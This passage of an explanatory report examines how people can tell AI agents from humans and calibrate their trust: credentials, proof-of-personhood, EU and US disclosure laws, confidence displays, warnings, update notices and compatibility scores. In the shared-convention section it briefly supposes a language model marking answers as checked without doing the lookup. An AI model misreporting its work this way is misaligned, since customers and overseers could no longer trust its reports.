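The check also gives the bank Ana's name and the limits of the agent's authority, which could weaken her position in a negotiation. If the bank sees that the agent may agree to £200 a month, it has little reason to accept £150. Some credentials let the holder show only selected facts, such as that the agent may agree to the sum proposed. If the bank has to contact the issuer for every check, the issuer also learns where Ana's agent has used the credential.

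### Proving that someone is a person

A credential that identifies AIs cannot prove that an actor without one is human, because an AI can omit its credential. Proof-of-personhood schemes instead give credentials to people. The best known is World, which scans people's irises and was co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

In a typical scheme, a person enrols by showing a physical trait or an official document, and the operator checks that nobody has enrolled with it before. The person's phone then stores a secret number, and the operator adds a coded version of that number to a public list. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that it holds a secret matching an entry on the list without revealing which entry. The phone also sends a code that is the same each time that person uses that website but different on every other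 website. The website can therefore stop one person from opening a hundred accounts, but it cannot match its users with those of another website.

Such a proof shows that the account is tied to one enrolled person, but not that this person is writing the messages, since they may have handed the account to an AI or rented it to a stranger. A fingerprint check on the phone shows only that someone approved the login. The scheme makes deception more expensive but still possible. A fraudster who wants 10,000 accounts has to find 10,000 people willing to lend their credentials, which raises c in the formula for every account.

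A missing credential is weak evidence that an account is a bot. Suppose a website has 900 human users and 100 bots. If 70% of the humans have enrolled and 10% of the bots use rented credentials, humans hold 630 of the 640 accounts with a credential, or 98%, but they also hold 270 of the 360 accounts without one, or 75%. A website that treated every account without a credential as a bot would turn away those 270 people, including some who could not enrol or did not want to give anyone a scan of their eyes.

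The main privacy risk comes at enrolment, because people can replace a stolen password but not an iris. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to temporarily stop collecting data in the country. Even if the operator deletes the scans, users have to trust that it has done so. The code for each website also links everything a person does on that site, so one post with their real name could reveal who wrote all the others.

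### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them so that people are told they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* explains that lawmakers postponed only the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. That extension ended on 2 December.

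The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The stated purpose is to enable people to avoid over-relying on AI systems and to calibrate their trust in them, which is close to the concern of much of the research on trust.

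The notice has to be plain and visible. It is not enough to put a sentence in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant", or state generally that a website's services use AI. An AI must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused. One notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where being misled is more dangerous, for example in financial or health advice. For phone calls, the law firm CMS advises a spoken notice at the start and reminders during longer calls.

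AI agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The European Commission mentions credentials that others can verify as one way to do this, and suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold them.

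No notice is needed if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. A help-desk chatbot does not qualify if users may mistake its replies for a person's. Knowing that such chatbots exist is not enough, because people may still fail to recognise one. This seems right, given how badly people did in the text-chat experiments.

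Article 50 leaves two gaps that matter for misplaced reliance. A clerk who reviews and sends an AI's draft need not mention the AI, so a customer can receive the AI's mistake under a person's name. A company also need not say that a human is doing what appears to be an AI's work, although general consumer law may forbid misleading people about it. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

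National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with some leniency for smaller companies. By the formula above, a company that gains €1 million by leaving out the notice is better off complying only if its chance of a €15 million fine is above one in 15. Customers rarely recognise an undisclosed AI, so authorities may have to test services themselves to make a fine that likely.

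American rules vary by state and are mostly narrower. Since 2019, California has banned using bots to deceive people online about their artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah's law, passed in 2024 and amended a year later, generally requires a business to disclose that it is using AI when a consumer clearly asks. In certain high-risk conversations, members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked. A 2025 Maine law requires a notice when a reasonable consumer could mistake a company's chatbot for a person. California added a similar rule for companion chatbots in January 2026, with a reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors.

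A rule that requires companies to disclose an AI only when a customer asks doesn't help customers unless they already suspect they are dealing with one. Moffatt knew that Air Canada's chatbot was not an employee and would have had no reason to ask, and the Cursor user who did not suspect "Sam" would not have thought to.

Neither Article 50's notice requirement for interactive AI systems nor any of these state laws requires an AI to name its model or version. The Commission considers a purely technical description, such as a statement that the system uses large language models, insufficient by itself. A company can therefore replace the model behind its chatbot and keep the same "AI" label, which would still be true even if the new model were much less accurate.

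## Reliability information, training and limits on the actors

A customer who knows that a clerk is an AI still has to find out how often it is right. The service's operator can supply that information or arrange the service so that customers lose less when they guess wrong.

### Track records

A shop could publish each clerk's record, such as how many of the last 100 answers proved wrong, and customers could rely only on clerks with five errors or fewer. In the boiler example, where human clerks are right 90% of the time and AIs 98%, about 6% of the humans would pass by luck and 1.5% of the AIs would fail. When 80% of the clerks are AIs, customers who follow this rule gain an average of £0.46 per question without needing to know which clerks are AIs. With true labels and accurate beliefs, they would gain £0.48.

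Few customers could compile such a record from their own dealings. According to the review *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones, so they may miss a gap of eight points.

People also revise their estimates less often than averages suggest. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their experiment with the three-task assistant, in which participants estimated the AI's accuracy after each of 7,200 trials. In 67.3% of cases, participants gave the same estimate as before. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required, compared with 49% across all trials. The 95% figure excludes every case in which the estimate stayed the same, so it does not show that people learn well. Some participants who gave the same estimate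 may have changed their minds slightly but rounded to the same number. A published tally would preserve these small changes.

Someone has to check the answers, and each clerk needs a lasting identity so that a careless one can't start again under a new name. Updating a clerk also makes its old record misleading. If a clerk's reliability fell from 98% to 90%, its record would take about 38 more answers, on average, to reach five errors in 100. A busy clerk might give that many answers in an hour, but a single customer might take years to ask that many questions.

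### Making actors easier to tell apart

People also have to connect a record with the right actor. Lopez et al. tested whether separate voices help. Their 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 rounds. In the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

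| | Living room, before and after | Other rooms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 → 21 | 46 → 65 |
| Four voices | 45 → 24 | 45 → 42 |

With four voices, students' trust changed significantly only for the living room, as Lopez et al. had hoped. But nothing failed in the other rooms, so trust in them should have been close to 100, and students who heard one voice came nearer to that. Those students also distinguished the good rooms from the bad one more sharply, by 44 points instead of 18. Separate voices therefore limited the loss of trust to the living room but did not make trust more accurate. They also had no significant effect on how often students used the assistants. Similarly, giving drones different names had not significantly affected fighter pilots' trust.

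### Displayed confidence

A clerk's average accuracy cannot show which answers are wrong, but an AI's displayed confidence in each answer might. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then saw the result. The AI was right 70% of the time and usually showed more confidence when it was right.

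Participants judged 89% of the answers correctly. They would have scored 70% by accepting every answer, and about 91% by making the best possible use of the confidence figures. The display therefore seems to have helped them tell good answers from bad ones, although there was no comparison group that played without it.

Another group saw the AI give five wrong answers in a row after the tenth question, all with a displayed confidence of 70% or more. The AI displayed accurate confidence again for the remaining 45 questions, but these participants kept their bets low, at an average of 5 cents instead of 7. They judged 78% of answers correctly and earned 4.0 cents per question after the errors instead of 5.2. Their distrust lasted for dozens of questions after the displayed confidence became accurate again, but sessions averaged under seven minutes, and nobody measured whether it lasted for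 days.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. One had no clear effect on bets, three lowered them, and five lowered them further. Seven or nine lowered bets no more than five did, but participants' earnings kept falling, from 4.0 cents per question after five to 3.7 after seven and 2.9 after nine. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five wrong answers had relearned to judge answers almost as well as people who had seen none (90% and 92%), but they still trusted the answers less overall, betting 5.3 cents instead of 6.8.

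The distrust also spread between subjects. When the confidently wrong answers concerned only mathematics or only trivia, bets on the other subject fell by more than half as much as bets on the affected one. Five right answers shown with low confidence did somewhat less harm than five wrong ones shown with high confidence, so a developer who cannot make the confidence figures accurate should understate them rather than overstate them. A 2026 review, *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, recommends that systems also explain low confidence so that people know what to check.

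### Prompts when reliance looks wrong

People can overlook a display that is always there. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants used a simulated drone to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could examine the road image themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time until a storm began, and 50% of the time after that. A gauge on the screen showed its current reliability throughout. Some groups also got a prompt if they kept choosing the drone during the storm.

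Without prompts, people examined 15% of the images themselves before the storm and 22% during it, not a significant change, although they had seen the gauge drop, heard the thunder and watched the screen go dark. In the group that read "This choice might not be a good idea", the share rose from 17% to 63%. A red triangle, a falling tone and a drone with cartoon eyes had weaker effects, and the share with each was about 40% during the storm.

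Participants who read the message were also better at telling potholes from sound road during the storm, with a d′ of 0.92 compared with 0.38 for those without prompts. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 60%, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports better team performance, which holds for d′ but not for accuracy. The results exclude 78 of the 194 participants because their drones strayed and they ran out of time.

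The software determined when the drone was unreliable, so the experiment does not show that people learned to judge this themselves. It also tested only over-reliance. Outside the laboratory, a prompt needs good estimates of both the AI's reliability and the user's. A shop could estimate how reliable its clerks are, but a car that warned its driver about another company's car would need data that the other company may not share. Prompts do spare people the added workload of watching a permanent gauge.

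### Reminders, and deciding before seeing advice

A simpler measure is to tell people at the start that AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same mixture of cells. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who had read that 20% of the advice was wrong misjudged 13% of these ten samples. Those who had read that 80% was correct misjudged 20%, and those who had read neither statement misjudged 29%. Only the difference between students who had read the 20% warning and those who had read neither statement was significant, and only in the later trials.

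All three groups did equally well on the other samples, so the reminder helped students spot wrong advice without making them reject good advice. Students who got no information followed the AI's wrong advice most often, even though they later estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate. Knowing how often an AI errs evidently does not make people look for the errors.

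A general warning also reduced errors on the critical samples in the second experiment (198 people), from about 30% to 17%. In the third (243 people), it made little difference while the AI was advising participants: those who were warned misjudged 32% of these samples and those who were not misjudged 35%, compared with 4% for people who had no AI. After the AI was switched off, the error rates were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for the group that had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning stopped people from copying the AI's mistakes later, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence.

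These participants could check the advice by looking at the cells. A warning helps much less when a customer does not know which part fits the boiler.

Some designs make people think before they accept advice, for example by having them answer first or wait for the AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared such designs with ones that showed the advice and an explanation immediately. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The AI gave correct advice for 75% of the meals.

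| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first reduced how often they followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%, but it did not improve their results overall. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time after thinking first and 72% when they saw the advice immediately. They followed less of the bad advice, but also slightly less of the good. This trade-off is better when a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good, as in the boiler example.

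People disliked the effort of thinking first, and Buçinca and colleagues report that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more from these designs. The study took about 15 minutes, so it does not show whether an employee would still think first after a thousand questions.

### Training

Training can combine these measures, because a trainer knows the right answers and can choose the examples. The trainer can also make sure that trainees see rare errors. Someone who practises 50 times with an AI that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of seeing no errors, so the trainer has to include some deliberately. But if half of the practice cases are failures, trainees who learn only from outcomes will expect the AI to fail half the time. The trainer therefore has to teach which cases go wrong and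 give the true error rate separately.

Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less, and note that a bad first impression can also make people avoid a useful system. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians, which suggests that professional education helps, but they were not assigned to it at random. An employer could isolate the effect of training by training randomly chosen staff and comparing how they and untrained staff treat right and wrong advice months later.

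Training suits pilots, doctors and bank staff, who use the same systems for years, though they may need to repeat part of it after each update. Customers and passing drivers don't receive this training.

### Notices and staged releases

What people have learned about an AI may no longer be true after its developer changes the system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that users may assume the newest version is better and may adjust slowly if they cannot see how its reasoning has changed. *Update Opacity* (2026) points out that a redesigned interface or a change in human oversight can also make what users have learned less reliable.

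The simplest remedy is to tell users about the update. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) compared a written notice with demonstrations. Participants corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a board, and the agent changed after each of five rounds of corrections. One group read only that the agent had changed. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just seen, a random board, or a board where the two versions' scores differed most.

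Demonstrations on the board with the largest difference between versions significantly improved people's ability to tell whether an update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse. They also countered a tendency to assume that feedback always helps, which may have been unusually strong here because the participants had given the feedback themselves. A board chosen for its large difference shows which version is better, but not how much better it usually is.

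A bare update notice could even mislead people. Solomon and colleagues cite one study in which a notice of an update helped restore trust after failures, and another in which users often kept their trust after an update reduced performance. If both patterns hold, announcing a worse version could raise trust in it. Notices also reach only people with an account, so they would miss a driver waiting at a junction for an updated robotaxi to pass.

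A staged release gives an update to a few users first. Suppose a shop's AI clerks answer 10,000 questions a day, an update cuts their reliability from 98% to 90%, and the shop takes two days to notice. Each question then costs customers £1.60 more, or £32,000 in total. If only 5% of questions went to the new version, the total would be £1,600. Customers would not notice the problem themselves, because their pooled estimate of reliability would fall only from 98% to 97.6%. The shop would have to check the new version's answers, and a check of 100 would find more than five errors about 94% of the time. Staged release also delays good updates, and customers meet two versions under one name until the release is complete.

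### Better or more predictable?

An update that makes an AI more accurate can still make its users worse off. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's advice about elderly patients. A new version is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but its errors now concern elderly patients, and the doctor accepts them.

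Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers sorted objects with an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the object sorted correctly for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. Workers could profit only by learning when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

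After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got a new version that made no new errors, for example one that failed only on small blue squares, and their results improved. Others got a version that failed on different objects than before, and they did worse than workers whose Marvin never improved.

The stakes explain why. A worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails earns 3.2 cents a round. Suppose the new version errs only on objects where the worker has learned to trust Marvin. Out of 100 objects, the worker then accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 0.2 cents a round. After learning the new pattern, the worker earns 3.4 cents a round, only 0.2 more than with the old version. If relearning takes 20 rounds, the worker needs about 300 more to recover the loss. A developer who released such an update every 100 rounds would leave the worker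 permanently worse off, even though each version was more accurate than the last.

Developers can measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

When Bansal and colleagues retrained models on more data to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The new models therefore failed on between 24% and 60% of the cases that the old ones had got right. (They were better at ranking cases by risk, which a model can be while getting more individual cases wrong.)

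A developer can reduce such errors by changing what the new model is trained to minimise:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalises new errors more heavily. In these tests, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more, and at the extreme they would have to give up much of the update's improvement to keep the model predictable. The better choice depends on how much harm a new error does, how fast users relearn, and how long they will keep the version.

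*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the compatibility of model updates to each user, since a new error matters most to people who encounter that kind of case. Choosing the best method for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, though results varied widely between users. But tailoring creates more versions of a system, so one person's experience becomes a poorer guide for another. Tailoring also cannot help with strangers, because a self-driving car cannot adapt its braking to the past experience of every driver it passes.

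### Making it matter less who is who

Someone who meets an actor for three seconds can use hardly any of this information. Other measures protect people who cannot tell the actors apart. The table applies four of them to the boiler example when half the clerks are AIs. Customers stand to gain £1 or lose £19, so the threshold for relying on a clerk is 95%. The pooled estimate is just below that, at 94%, so without any of these measures customers don't rely on any clerk.

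| Measure | What changes | Customers rely on | Average gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | nobody | £0 |
| Minimum standard | Humans' reliability, from 90% to 96% | everyone | £0.40 |
| Shared convention | The reliability gap among answers marked as checked, from 8 points to 0.5 | answers marked as checked | £0.50 |
| Separate channels | The share of AIs, from 50% to 0% in one channel and 100% in the other | the AI channel | £0.30 |
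| Smaller loss | The loss, from £19 to £5, and so the threshold, from 95% to 83% | everyone | £0.64 |

These gains are calculated rather than observed in the field. The calculations leave out what each measure costs and assume that customers learn how reliable the clerks have become. A shop could test the gains by introducing a measure in some branches and recording how often customers act on right and wrong answers.

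A minimum standard has to lift the weaker actors above the threshold. If the standard raised the human clerks only to 92%, the pooled estimate would reach exactly 95%. Customers might then start to rely on everyone, including the humans, who would still lose them £0.60 per question. Raising the humans to 96% might require a colleague to check each answer, which would be worthwhile only if a check cost less than £0.80. Proving that an actor meets a standard also takes longer as the stakes rise. By the earlier rule of thumb, 60 right answers in a row show that a clerk errs less than 5% of the time, while the junction example needed 260,000 encounters without a failure.

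A shared convention can help without making anyone more skilled. Suppose every clerk has to say whether they have looked up the part. Human clerks look up 80 of every 100 parts and get 78 right, and they guess the other 20 and get 12 right. Their answers are still right 90% of the time overall, but those marked as checked are right 97.5% of the time, almost the same as the AIs', which are all checked. Customers can rely on any checked answer and phone the manufacturer about the rest. The convention fails if a language model marks an answer as checked without looking anything up, so the shop's software would have to confirm each lookup.

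Road conventions include signalling only when about to change lanes and speeding up when the traffic does. Conventions limit actors that could do better by behaving differently. If an automated car reacts faster than a person, it can safely leave a shorter gap to the car ahead, but it would have to keep the usual gap to remain predictable. Conventions can also make many actors fail together, as when market makers all follow the same rule for limiting losses.

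Separate channels help customers as much as a truthful label on every clerk, and customers need only learn which channel gives good answers. Separation also works with some mixing, since the AI channel stays above the threshold until more than 37.5% of its clerks are human. But it can leave staff in one channel idle while customers queue in the other. On roads, lack of space is an even bigger problem. If automated cars make up 10% of traffic and get one lane of a three-lane motorway, each of the other two lanes carries 35% more traffic than before. The lanes also meet at exits and junctions, where drivers most need to predict each other.

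Reducing the loss from a mistake lowers the threshold. A shop could ask customers to compare the new part with the old one before fitting it, and take back unopened parts, so that a wrong answer costs £5 in wasted time and postage. Halts in share trading also limit the loss from mistakes.

A refund is different because it moves part of the loss to the shop. If a wrong answer still costs £19 and the shop pays £14 of it, customers will rely on everyone and gain £0.64 per question, but the shop will pay £0.84. Together they are £0.20 worse off per question than when customers relied on nobody. The refund is useful only if it makes the shop act on information its customers lack, for example by sending these questions to the AIs or checking the human clerks' answers.

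A refund cannot undo a serious crash, but lower speeds can make crashes less harmful. If a lower limit halved the harm in the junction example, the driver could accept twice as many failures to brake, which would still be only one failure in about 43,000 encounters.
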